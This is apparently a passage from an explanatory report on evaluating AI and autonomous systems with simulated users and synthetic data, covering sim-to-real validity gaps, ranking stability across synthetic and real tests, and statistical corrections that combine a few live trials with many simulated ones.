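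The scores are more useful for finding weaknesses. The experts found that models struggled with local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combine several rules. Scores for individual topics are less reliable because many topics have few questions. They range from 41.2% for denials, which has three questions, to 86.1% for certification periods, which has two. Among the four topics with at least 20 questions, scores range only from 54.8% to 60.3%.

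Tests that supply all the facts can rank models very differently from tests that don't. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) has models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 households and compares their answers with those of a tax and benefit calculator. GPT-6 Sol ranked first there on 30 September with 95.0%, but 40th of 50 on Public Benefits Bench with 56.63%. Claude Opus 5, the leader on Public Benefits Bench, was 20th on PolicyBench with 84.0%. Some of that difference came from a setting that turned off Claude Opus 5's extended reasoning, and it scored 90.0% when PolicyEngine ran it again with reasoning allowed. The two tests also differ in subject and marking, but the contrast is a good reason for an agency to choose a test that resembles its intended use, because calculating benefits from a completed form requires different skills from advising a caller.

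### Are simulated claimants as confused as real ones?

Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 to play the beneficiary because it followed its instructions with 99.89% fidelity. This is evidence that the model stuck to its role, but it doesn't show that the model behaved like a real beneficiary. In the Missouri conversation, the model asked five sets of detailed questions in one message and ended by accurately summarising everything it had learned.

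Direct comparisons with people come mainly from other services. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and retail problems to an AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to help:

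- When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.
- It was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.
- Simulators often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, while people left the agent to ask for them.
- People complained when something went wrong, while simulators tended to try another approach politely.

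The human participants were also playing a role, following instructions that specified their goals. A real claimant whose food benefits have stopped may be less patient and less sure of the facts, so the difference could be larger in a benefits office.

Simulated customers may understate an agent's success with real people as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with people from four countries on 18 retail tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some improvement was likely, because tasks selected for five failures tend to go better on another attempt. But on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% with Americans, and selection does not explain that drop.

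The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Simulated and human results differed by an average of about 12 points for Standard American English and 20 for AAVE. An agency that relied on these simulated customers would overlook much of the difficulty that AAVE speakers have with the agent.

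Health advice raises a similar problem, because people may not know which symptoms to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, replaced each human participant with a simulated user. The language models scored better with the simulated users, and the results varied less than they did with people. The two sets of results were only weakly correlated, so subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated scores would not have predicted where people would run into trouble.

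Simulators may still be good enough to rank systems on some tasks. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did in maths tutoring and document writing. But the choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice between two similar systems. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. An agency comparing chatbots should at least use the same simulator for all of them and check whether a second simulator produces the same ranking.

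Telling a simulator to act more like a person does not reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini instructions based on what they had learned about real customers and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Testers can find failures by writing specific mistakes into the simulated claimant's script. Suppose a benefit has an income limit of $2,000 a month before tax, and the claimant earns $2,200 but takes home $1,850. When the chatbot asks about income, the claimant answers "$1,850". The chatbot should ask whether this is before or after tax. If it simply compares $1,850 with the limit, it will wrongly tell the claimant that they qualify. The test would miss this failure if the simulated claimant always gave complete and accurate answers.

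Longer conversations can reveal failures that a test of the first reply would miss. Vals AI ran 648 simulated conversations in which teenagers disclosed concerns or resisted advice, and 27.5% failed at least one critical safety check. Some of these failures came late in the conversation.

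## Do results on synthetic data hold on real data?

The airline agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, and the radar classifiers made about half as many errors on simulated images as on real ones. Neither comparison explains what the simulation got wrong. A validity gap can come from three kinds of error:

- The simulation can have the wrong frequencies, for example dust in half of all cases when it really occurs in a tenth.
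- The system can behave differently in a simulated condition than in the real one. Simulators often ignore friction, changing light, noise and sensor delays, as Liu and David note.
- A condition can be missing from the simulation altogether.

### Splitting the validity gap

If no condition is missing, wrong frequencies and wrong behaviour add up exactly to the gap:

real failure rate − simulated failure rate = sum of (real frequency − simulated frequency) × simulated failure rate in that condition + sum of real frequency × (real − simulated failure rate in that condition)

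Suppose that an agency tests a detector in clear and dusty air:

| Condition | Simulated frequency | Real frequency | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Dusty | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The overall failure rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6% in the simulation and 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% in reality. The difference of −1.2 points has two parts:

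wrong frequencies: (0.9 − 0.5) × 2% + (0.1 − 0.5) × 10% = −3.2 points

wrong behaviour: 0.9 × (2% − 2%) + 0.1 × (30% − 10%) = +2 points

The totals look close because the errors partly cancel. The simulation contains too much dust, which raises its failure rate, but the dust is too easy to see through, which lowers it. If the agency used good weather records to correct only the frequencies, its estimate would fall to 2.8%, further from the true rate than before. The errors would also stop cancelling at a site with dust 30% of the time, where the detector would fail in 10.4% of cases, compared with 6% in the simulation.

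Weather records are enough to correct the first part, but correcting the second takes real dusty cases with known answers.

The size of each part depends on the order of the correction. If the agency corrected the behaviour first, behaviour would account for +10 points and the frequencies for −11.2, with the same total. The split also depends on how finely the testers divide the conditions. Suppose the detector fails in 5% of light dust and 35% of heavy dust, both in the simulation and in reality. If five-sixths of the simulated dust is light and five-sixths of the real dust is heavy, the failure rates for dust as a whole are 10% and 30%, as in the table. The apparent error in behaviour would then be an error in the frequency of heavy dust, which the agency could correct without further tests.

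The formula cannot handle a condition missing from the simulation, because that condition has no simulated failure rate. Suppose 2% of real cases occur at night, which the simulation leaves out, and the detector fails in half of them. The real failure rate is then 0.98 × 4.8% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.7%. This is even closer to the simulated 6%, although the simulation now has all three kinds of error.

Without any night tests, the agency would know only that the failure rate at night is between 0 and 100%. The overall rate would then be between 4.7% and 6.7%, which may be precise enough for a detector like this one. But if the agency needed an overall failure rate below 0.1%, it could not accept the system without testing it at night.

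### Measures of similarity

Developers often support a simulation by showing that its output looks real, and they can also score the resemblance. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and patterns of two matching images, and identical images score 1. The Fréchet inception distance compares two collections of images, using features extracted by a neural network. Neither score depends on the system being tested.

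*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) surveyed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or detection results, but only 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three used measures from all four of the survey's categories, which are sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. The researchers point out that a more realistic image may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car only just brakes in time.

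An experiment with a model car shows how little we can learn from an overall score. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested two driving systems, a neural network that steers from camera images and a conventional program that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. Each system drove the car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulator that copied the car and the tracks. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

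| System and track | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 7 of 29 | 5 of 29 |

The car failed in 24% of the real runs and 17% of the simulated ones, but the simulation reproduced none of the real failures, so the totals alone make it look more accurate than it was. All five simulated failures were false alarms on one track, where the car failed every simulated run but no real run with the same driving system. With so few runs, chance may explain part of the difference on some tracks, but it is unlikely to explain the difference on this one.

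Similarity scores would not have predicted these results. The simulated camera images gave the right result on the easy track, even though they scored only 0.21 for structural similarity to the real ones. The simulated depth readings were off by only about 10 centimetres on average, but the simulation missed all four real failures on the hard track. When the researchers gave the program the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The failures therefore came from errors in detecting the obstacles, which the simulation made too easy.

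The team also tried mixed reality, in which the physical car drove with real sensor data and the computer added virtual obstacles to that data. The number of failures matched reality in all six rows of the table. This supports a view reported by testers at several companies in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), that a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing what it detects. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that they used a small car, simple tracks and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic, which may all have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators.

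Synthetic data can also mislead when its summary statistics match those of real data. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) criticises driving tests that judge artificial rain by its intensity alone. A rain machine could deliver as many millimetres per hour as a real storm and still produce larger drops or spread them less evenly. The study recommends comparing the artificial rain itself with real rain and checking whether detection gets worse in the same pattern under both.

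Some testers run the same scenario in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid if it occurs in all three of its simulators and as invalid if it depends on the simulator. This removes many false alarms, but it can discard a real failure if only one simulator includes its cause. Lambertenghi and colleagues object in their survey that simulators can produce matching results that differ from reality. If all three leave out sensor noise, for example, they will all miss the failures that noise causes.

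### A bound on the real error

Learning theory offers a more formal way to connect synthetic and real results. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. Their result applies to any classifier in a given family, so a tester can also use it to interpret a synthetic test. Apart from a term for the limited number of samples, it is:

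real error ≤ synthetic error + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence measures how different the two sets of inputs are. To estimate it, testers mix synthetic and real images and train another classifier to tell them apart. The divergence is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the share of images that classifier gets wrong. If it does no better than guessing, e is 50% and the divergence is zero. Testers don't need to label the objects in the real images, so an agency with plenty of unlabelled footage could do this cheaply.

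If a detector has a 6% error rate on synthetic images and the second classifier is wrong 45% of the time, half the divergence is 10 points, and the detector's error rate on real images is at most 16% plus λ. If the second classifier is wrong only 10% of the time, the limit rises to 86% plus λ, which is too high to be useful. This can happen even when the detector works equally well on both sets, because a faint tint in the synthetic images may be enough for the second classifier to identify them. Testers may also underestimate the divergence if they don't find the best possible classifier for separating the images.

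The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family could achieve on both kinds of data. It is large when the right answers differ between the two. Suppose an agency's synthetic benefit records look exactly like real ones, so the divergence is zero. But their labels follow last year's rules, and the new rules change the answer in 20% of cases. No classifier can give both answers to the same record, so λ is at least 20 percentage points.

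An agency usually cannot work out λ without some labelled real data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, so the bound cannot replace tests on real data. It is also too loose for most comparisons. The bound gives both classifiers the same allowance for error, so it guarantees their ranking only if their synthetic errors differ by more than twice that allowance. With an allowance of 10 points, one would have to beat the other by more than 20 points on synthetic data.

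### The October 2026 drone study

A ranking of systems on synthetic data can hold on real data even when theory does not guarantee it. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with two sets of drone images in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*. In one set, the same system ranked first on both synthetic and real images, but in the other, the system that was best on real images ranked last on synthetic ones.

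The first set was for finding debris on roads. The researchers used an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, to add debris to frames from real drone videos. An AI model and then a human reviewer rejected bad images, and people drew and checked boxes around the debris. This produced 200 synthetic images with 1,101 pieces of debris. The real test set had 76 images with 417 pieces. Four AI systems that take text instructions searched both sets, using the same settings on both.

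The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed objects)

Each cell in the table shows the real result first and the synthetic result second. The shares of debris found are calculated from the study's counts per image.

| System | F1 | Debris found | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
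| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 / 0.667 | 62% / 61% | 0.26 / 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 / 0.443 | 48% / 42% | 1.55 / 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 / 0.395 | 37% / 36% | 0.38 / 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 / 0.262 | 41% / 43% | 1.91 / 10.24 |

F1 scores were between 0.076 and 0.205 lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones, but the four systems ranked in the same order. Most of the drop came from false alarms. The share of debris that each system found changed by no more than about 6 percentage points, while Rex-Omni's false alarms rose more than fivefold. The synthetic images would therefore have given an agency a fairly good estimate of how much debris a system would miss, but a very poor estimate of how many false alarms its staff would have to check. The two sets had almost the same amount of debris per image (5.49 pieces in the real set and 5.51 in the synthetic one), so comparing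 those averages would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers also checked how much the order depended on which images were in the sets. They drew 10,000 new samples from each set, allowing the same image to appear more than once, and ranked the systems again each time. Gemini came first every time on both sets, with a clear lead over each of the other three systems. The differences among those three were too small to rank them reliably. When the team cut the synthetic set to 76 images, the size of the real set, Gemini still always came first. The full order matched the real order in only 71% of the samples, so the evidence is strong only for Gemini's first place.

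The second test used traffic objects, such as cars, vans and pedestrians. The real images were the 1,610 test images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. The 446 synthetic images came from another generator and showed fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending. The team tested four detectors trained on VisDrone images and scored them out of 100 by average precision, which measures both how well a detector finds objects and how closely it outlines them.

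| Detector | Real score | Synthetic score | Real rank | Synthetic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | 4 | 3 |

All four scores rose, and Faster R-CNN, the best detector on real images, came last on synthetic ones. The other three detectors stayed in the same order relative to each other.

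The ranking on real images is uncertain because only 2.2 points separate the four detectors, and the researchers did not repeat their resampling for this test. The order also depends on the measure. When a detection counted only if its box fitted the object closely, RF-DETR came last on the real images instead of second, though it still came first on the synthetic ones.

The reversal may also be due mostly to the scenes shown rather than to the images being synthetic. VisDrone is a general traffic collection, while the synthetic images show fires, boats and street stalls. Real photographs of those scenes might also have changed the ranking. The team had 194 real photographs of the five situations but used them only to compare image content. Running the detectors on them would have helped separate the effect of the scenes from the effect of the generator.

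### Missing small targets and pedestrians

The content of the synthetic images differed greatly from that of the real ones. For each situation, Zhi and colleagues calculated the share of synthetic objects that were as small as the smallest quarter of real objects. The share would be about 25% if the sizes matched, but it was 1.05% for illegal parking, 0.78% for illegal fishing and 0.35% for water rescues. The other two situations also had too few small objects. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real parking images and none of the synthetic ones, while cars appeared in 70% of the real images and all of the synthetic ones.

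A gap like this can reverse a ranking even if the synthetic images are otherwise perfect. Suppose detector A finds 60% of small objects and 80% of larger ones, while detector B finds 30% and 88%. If a quarter of real objects are small, A finds 75% of them overall and B finds 73.5%. If only 1% of the synthetic objects are small, A finds 79.8% and B finds 87.4%. Both detectors score higher on the synthetic images, where B beats A even though A finds more of the real objects. For a water rescue service, the small objects may be the swimmers it most needs to find.

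Zhi and colleagues do not claim that the missing small objects caused the reversal in their own test. They measured the gap against the 194 photographs, not VisDrone, and did not test the effect of changing the objects' size. Their two tests also differed in the task, the systems, the real images and the generator, so comparing them doesn't show which difference determines whether a ranking holds. The real debris set was small, and the debris images came from separate scenes instead of matched pairs. The study covers only detection, not the safety of a complete drone. The researchers conclude that synthetic images should supplement real tests, and that an agency has to check them again for each task and group of systems.

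### When rankings carry over

Whether a ranking carries over depends on how much each system's score changes:

synthetic lead of A over B = real lead of A over B + (change in A's score − change in B's score)

On road debris, Gemini led Qwen3-VL by 0.200 on real images. On synthetic images, Gemini scored 0.076 lower and Qwen3-VL 0.099 lower, so Gemini kept its lead. In the traffic test, Faster R-CNN led RF-DETR by only 1.3 points on real data. On synthetic data, Faster R-CNN scored 5.9 points higher and RF-DETR 20.0 points higher, which put Faster R-CNN about 13 points behind. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) finds that a ranking can hold when the synthetic and real distributions differ, and looks for the conditions that ensure it.

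Researchers measure how well a ranking carries over in several ways. *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) counts the share of pairs that the synthetic test puts in the right order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robots, uses three other measures. Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation takes account of how much a wrong order matters. For each system, it takes the wrongly ordered pair with the largest difference in real scores, and then it averages these differences over all systems. The scores from the drone study give these values:

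| Measure | Road debris | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | −0.46 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0 | 1.8 points out of 100 |

The traffic result looks very poor on the first three measures but only mildly bad on the last. An agency that trusted the synthetic test and chose RF-DETR would have lost only 1.3 points on the real images, because the detectors' scores were so close. The result also depends on which systems are compared. Without Faster R-CNN, all the remaining pairs would be in the right order. Including several versions of one system can distort the count in the same way, a problem noted in the 2018 study, because the test may get all of them right or all of them wrong.

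A high correlation is easier to obtain when the systems perform very differently. *Tacinf* (2026), a study of robots with a sense of touch, found a correlation of 0.998 between simulated and real success rates for eight systems. Two of the eight never succeeded, and without them the correlation was 0.961. Both figures are high, but a simulation that can separate good systems from very poor ones may still be unable to show an agency which of two good finalists is better.

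Other recent robot studies mostly support using simulation for rankings. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in a simulator and tested three kinds of robot controller on two tasks. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones in all but one case, but comparisons between the controllers held. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that simulated scores were slightly too high but correlated strongly with real ones across four tasks. Its robots started from positions like those in the simulator's training data, so the study provides less evidence about unusual situations, which matter most in a stress test.

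A simulation can predict how often a system completes its task much better than how often it breaks a safety rule. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models that control a robot arm, on tasks such as opening a drawer without knocking anything over. Each model did 30 simulated and 30 real runs in each of four settings. In all four, the simulation ranked the models in the same order as the real runs by how often they completed the task safely. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for completing the task, but only 0.09 for breaking a safety rule.

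The simulation was therefore useful for ranking the models but not for estimating how often they would break a rule. It also found failures that occurred with the physical arm. For example, one model knocked over an object before opening the drawer in both settings. Part of the mismatch in the rates may come from the experiment itself. Software judged safety in the simulation, while a human operator judged it on the real arm, and the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. With only thirty runs, the standard error is also large, about 7 percentage points for a model that breaks a rule in 20% of runs.

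A ranking can also fail because the synthetic data favour one type of system. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) examined synthetic records generated by a neural network. Researchers who chose between prediction models using these records alone tended to pick complex neural networks, which copied the generator's patterns well, including its mistakes, and did worse on real data. More synthetic records made the problem worse, because the complex models could copy the generator more closely. Testing each model on records from other generators gave a ranking close to the ranking on real data. An agency that buys its test records and software from one supplier should therefore ask whether the same kind of model produced both.

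When real data are scarce, developers can also use synthetic images to choose between image classifiers, which lets them train on all the real images instead of holding some back. The choice is significantly more reliable when they first calibrate the synthetic error rates to fit real data.

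## How can a small number of real trials correct simulated results?

An agency may be able to run 100 live trials and 10,000 simulated ones. If it also runs the 100 live scenarios in the simulator, testers can measure how far the simulated results differ from the live ones and use those differences to correct the failure rate from the 10,000 simulated runs. The corrected rate is right on average even if the simulator is not, and it can be more precise than an estimate from the live trials alone.

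### The corrected estimate

Suppose that a vehicle detector gives these results in 100 scenarios, each run once live and once in simulation:

| | Fails in simulation | Works in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails live | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Works live | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The detector also fails in 8% of 10,000 other simulated scenarios. In the paired trials, it failed 2 percentage points more often live than in simulation, so the simplest correction adds 2 points to the 8% and gives 10%. The general formula is:

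corrected failure rate = live failure rate − c × (simulated failure rate on the paired scenarios − simulated failure rate on the large set)

With c = 1, this is 12% − (10% − 8%) = 10%, as before. The simulated detector failed more often on the paired scenarios than on the large set. The 100 live scenarios were therefore probably a little harder than average by chance, and the live rate of 12% is probably too high. The coefficient c sets how much of the difference to subtract.

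If both sets of scenarios come from the same conditions, the two simulated rates are equal on average. The correction then averages out to zero, and any fixed c gives the right answer on average, even if the simulator always misses half the failures. The choice of c affects only the precision. With n paired trials and a very large simulated set, the variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = (variance of live results − 2c × covariance + c² × variance of simulated results) / n

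This is smallest when c equals the covariance divided by the variance of the simulated results. In the example, the detector fails both live and in simulation in 8% of scenarios, compared with 12% × 10% = 1.2% if the two were unrelated:

c = (0.08 − 0.012) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.76

The corrected failure rate is then 12% − 0.76 × 2% ≈ 10.5%. Its standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the live trials alone.

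### How many live trials the simulation is worth

With the best coefficient, the variance formula simplifies to:

variance of corrected estimate = (1 − ρ²) × variance of live estimate

Here ρ is the correlation between live and simulated results across the paired trials. If ρ is 0.7, roughly as in the example, 100 live trials are as informative as 100 / (1 − 0.49), or about 196, live trials without a simulation. If ρ is 0.3, they are only as informative as about 110.

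This correlation differs from those in ranking studies, which compare the average scores of several systems. A simulator can rank systems perfectly and still predict poorly which trials one of them will fail.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the formula for a limited number of simulated runs. With n paired trials and k further simulated scenarios, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ² × k / (k + n). If ρ is 0.7, 100 paired trials give the same precision as about 132 live trials alone when 100 further scenarios are simulated, and about 180 when 1,000 are, but never more than 196. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, also point out that simulated data keep getting cheaper, but the precision of such methods in general doesn't improve in proportion while live trials remain scarce.

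### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate. Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method from 2023, uses a machine-learning model's predictions in place of simulated results. For example, people classify a small sample of galaxy images, a model classifies all of them, and people use the model's errors on the sample to correct its totals. The original version uses c = 1, and a later one calculates c from the data.

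*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to testing AI models. Its "synthetic data" are labels that an AI model gave to real inputs, not simulated scenarios. In one experiment, people had compared answers from 20 chatbots, and GPT-4o mini judged the same answers. Adding its judgements to a small sample of human votes was as useful as having 20 to 25% more human votes. For image classifiers, the gain was about 50%.

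A benefits agency could do the same with a chatbot by having a language model mark all of its answers and experts mark a random sample of them. This would correct for the language model's marking errors but not for unrealistic questions, so the questions would still have to resemble those of real claimants.

### Experiments with cars and robots

At NVIDIA, Luo and colleagues paired recordings of an automated car's real drives with computer reconstructions of the same scenes. For junctions, they used 138 pairs and 781 further simulated runs to estimate how close the car came to another vehicle on average. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. The corrected estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives, and about 9% lower than the average of the 138 real drives alone. Because the correlation was so high, the number of simulated runs limited the precision. Even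 a perfect simulator could not have made the estimate more precise than one from 919 real drives (138 + 781).

An agency should not expect a similar gain when estimating how often failures occur. Every drive provides a distance measurement, but very few end in a collision. The simulator also started from a recording of each drive it had to reproduce. Luo and colleagues stress that their method estimates averages, and that testers must examine extreme cases and known types of failure separately.

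Their experiment with a four-legged robot was much less successful. The team measured the robot's error in following speed commands in 200 pairs of real and simulated runs, and the correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07. Adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6% overall because those 50 pairs could not be used again in the estimate.

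Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a photograph and repeated the real trials in simulation. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of further simulated ones:

| Robot controller | Correlation | Live trials saved |
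|---|---|---|
| Trained for a single task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

With a correlation of 0.72, the formula predicts a saving of about half. The team probably saved less because it kept c at 1 and used conservative confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples.

The last two rows differ only in whether the objects could start in a fourth, more difficult position. Without it, the correlation disappeared. The simulated results apparently reflected the greater difficulty of this position, but did not predict which trials would fail in the other three. An agency should therefore measure the correlation again whenever it changes the test conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), another framework for testing robot arms, uses the same correction.

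### Stopping the live trials early

Because live trials are expensive, testers want to stop as soon as the result is clear. With an ordinary statistical test, they can't keep checking the results and stop at the first favourable one, because each check adds another chance of a false conclusion. A sequential test accounts for repeated checks, and many recent ones work like a series of bets.

Suppose an agency wants to show that a detector's real failure rate is below 10%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 after every success and by 0.1 after every failure. If the real failure rate is p, each trial multiplies the stake by 1.1 − p on average, so the stake does not tend to grow if p is 10% or more. In that case, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agency can therefore check after every trial, and once the stake reaches 20 it can conclude with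 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. This takes 32 successes in a row, or 57 trials if one of them is a failure.

Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, use a sequential test for a different question, whether adding a synthetic dataset to the training data improves a model. They train one model with the synthetic data and one without, run both on the same real cases and record the difference in their errors. They assume that if the synthetic data had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model. They then flip the signs of the differences at random many times. If the real average difference is larger than nearly all the averages after flipping, the stake grows. If a batch of cases looks unpromising, the test carries the remaining stake over to a new batch.

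In one experiment, the models scheduled data packets in a wireless network. After only 16 test episodes, the method had identified 66% of the useful synthetic datasets, while a simpler sequential test had identified almost none. False positives stayed below the 10% target. However, the "real" network was also a simulation. The method also assumes that synthetic data never make a model worse on average, which an agency could not take for granted.

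### Choosing and pairing the live trials

The correction is right on average only if the live trials are a random sample of the intended conditions. Luo and colleagues note that developers often prefer to collect interesting or dangerous scenarios. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, recommends targeted real-world checks where a simulator's predictions are uncertain. Targeted checks are good for finding failures, but they would distort an estimate of the failure rate unless testers weighted them, as in importance sampling. The safest procedure is to list all the scenarios first and then choose at random which to run live.

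The large simulated set has to come from the same conditions too. Badithela and colleagues could not fully ensure this, because their extra simulated objects came from an online library rather than the collection of real objects. If the library objects were easier to pick up, the corrected success rate would be too high, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

Poor pairing lowers the correlation between real and simulated results, but does not bias the final result. Close pairing can be hard because a robot may drop an object in one trial and hold it in the next from almost the same position. To reduce this problem, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in the real and simulated versions and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real one. Pairing also requires organisations to cooperate. Seif and colleagues point out that in US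 defence programmes, contractors and government testers work separately and at different levels of realism, which makes their results hard to combine. An agency would need to record each live scenario in enough detail for a contractor to simulate it.

Exact pairing is sometimes impractical. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, tested a robot arm that stacked blocks, and they would have needed a motion-tracking system to measure each block's position precisely enough. Instead, they trained a neural network to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene, using 5,000 simulated runs and 100 real ones. They then photographed 200 more real scenes without running the robot and used the network's predictions for these in place of the large simulated set. The resulting estimate was more precise than one based on the 100 real runs alone.

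Testers should also keep the trials they use to improve the simulator separate from those they use for the correction. If they adjust the simulator until it reproduces the live trials, the remaining differences will look too small. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this double-dipping and show that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

### Too few trials or failures

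Testers usually have to calculate c from the same few live trials. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, work out when the error in c outweighs the benefit of the simulation. For results that follow a bell curve and a very large simulated set, the correction helps only if the correlation is above:

1 / √(n − 2)

The threshold is about 0.10 with 100 live trials and about 0.32 with 12, so a simulator with a correlation of 0.3 would make an estimate from 12 trials slightly worse. Mani and colleagues also found that calculating c and the confidence interval from the same trials tends to make the interval too narrow. They recommend splitting the trials in half, using each half to calculate c for the other, and averaging the results.

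Rare failures cause further problems. If a system fails in 1% of real cases, 100 live trials have a 37% chance of including no failures. When they include none, the calculated c and the corrected failure rate are both zero, whatever happened in the simulation. If c is instead fixed at 1, the estimate can be negative. For example, if the simulated failure rate is 1% in the paired scenarios and 0.8% in the large set, the estimate is 0 − (1% − 0.8%) = −0.2%.

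A simulator that produces too many failures also limits the correlation. If a system fails in 1% of live trials and 5% of simulated ones, the correlation cannot exceed 0.44, even if every live failure also occurs in the simulation. Combining 100 live trials with the simulation would then give at most the precision of 124 live trials alone.

### Conditions that no live trial covers

Suppose that a test range closes in heavy rain, so all the live trials take place in dry weather. The large simulated set includes rain as often as it occurs in real use:

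| Weather | Share of real use | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 5% | 7% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The real failure rate is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 40% = 10.3%, and the rate on the large simulated set is 5.5%. With c = 1 and enough trials for chance to be negligible, the corrected rate is 7% − (5% − 5.5%) = 7.5%. The correction has added the simulator's 2-point error in dry weather to the rainy scenarios as well, where the error is really 30 points. In general, with c = 1:

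remaining error = share of use without live trials × (simulator's error in those conditions − its error in the tested conditions)

Here it is 0.1 × (30 − 2) = 2.8 points. More simulated runs or dry trials would only narrow the confidence interval around 7.5%. The live trials alone would not help either, since they give 7%.

Twenty rainy trials would be enough to reveal the problem, because the detector would fail in about eight of them, while the simulator predicts two failures. The agency could then correct the failure rates for dry and rainy weather separately and weight each by how often that weather occurs. The rate in rain would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, but this would add only about 1.1 points of uncertainty to the overall rate, because rain makes up a tenth of real use. If the agency can never run live trials in heavy rain, it can report a corrected failure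 rate only for dry weather.

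## How much confidence does a simulation without failures justify?

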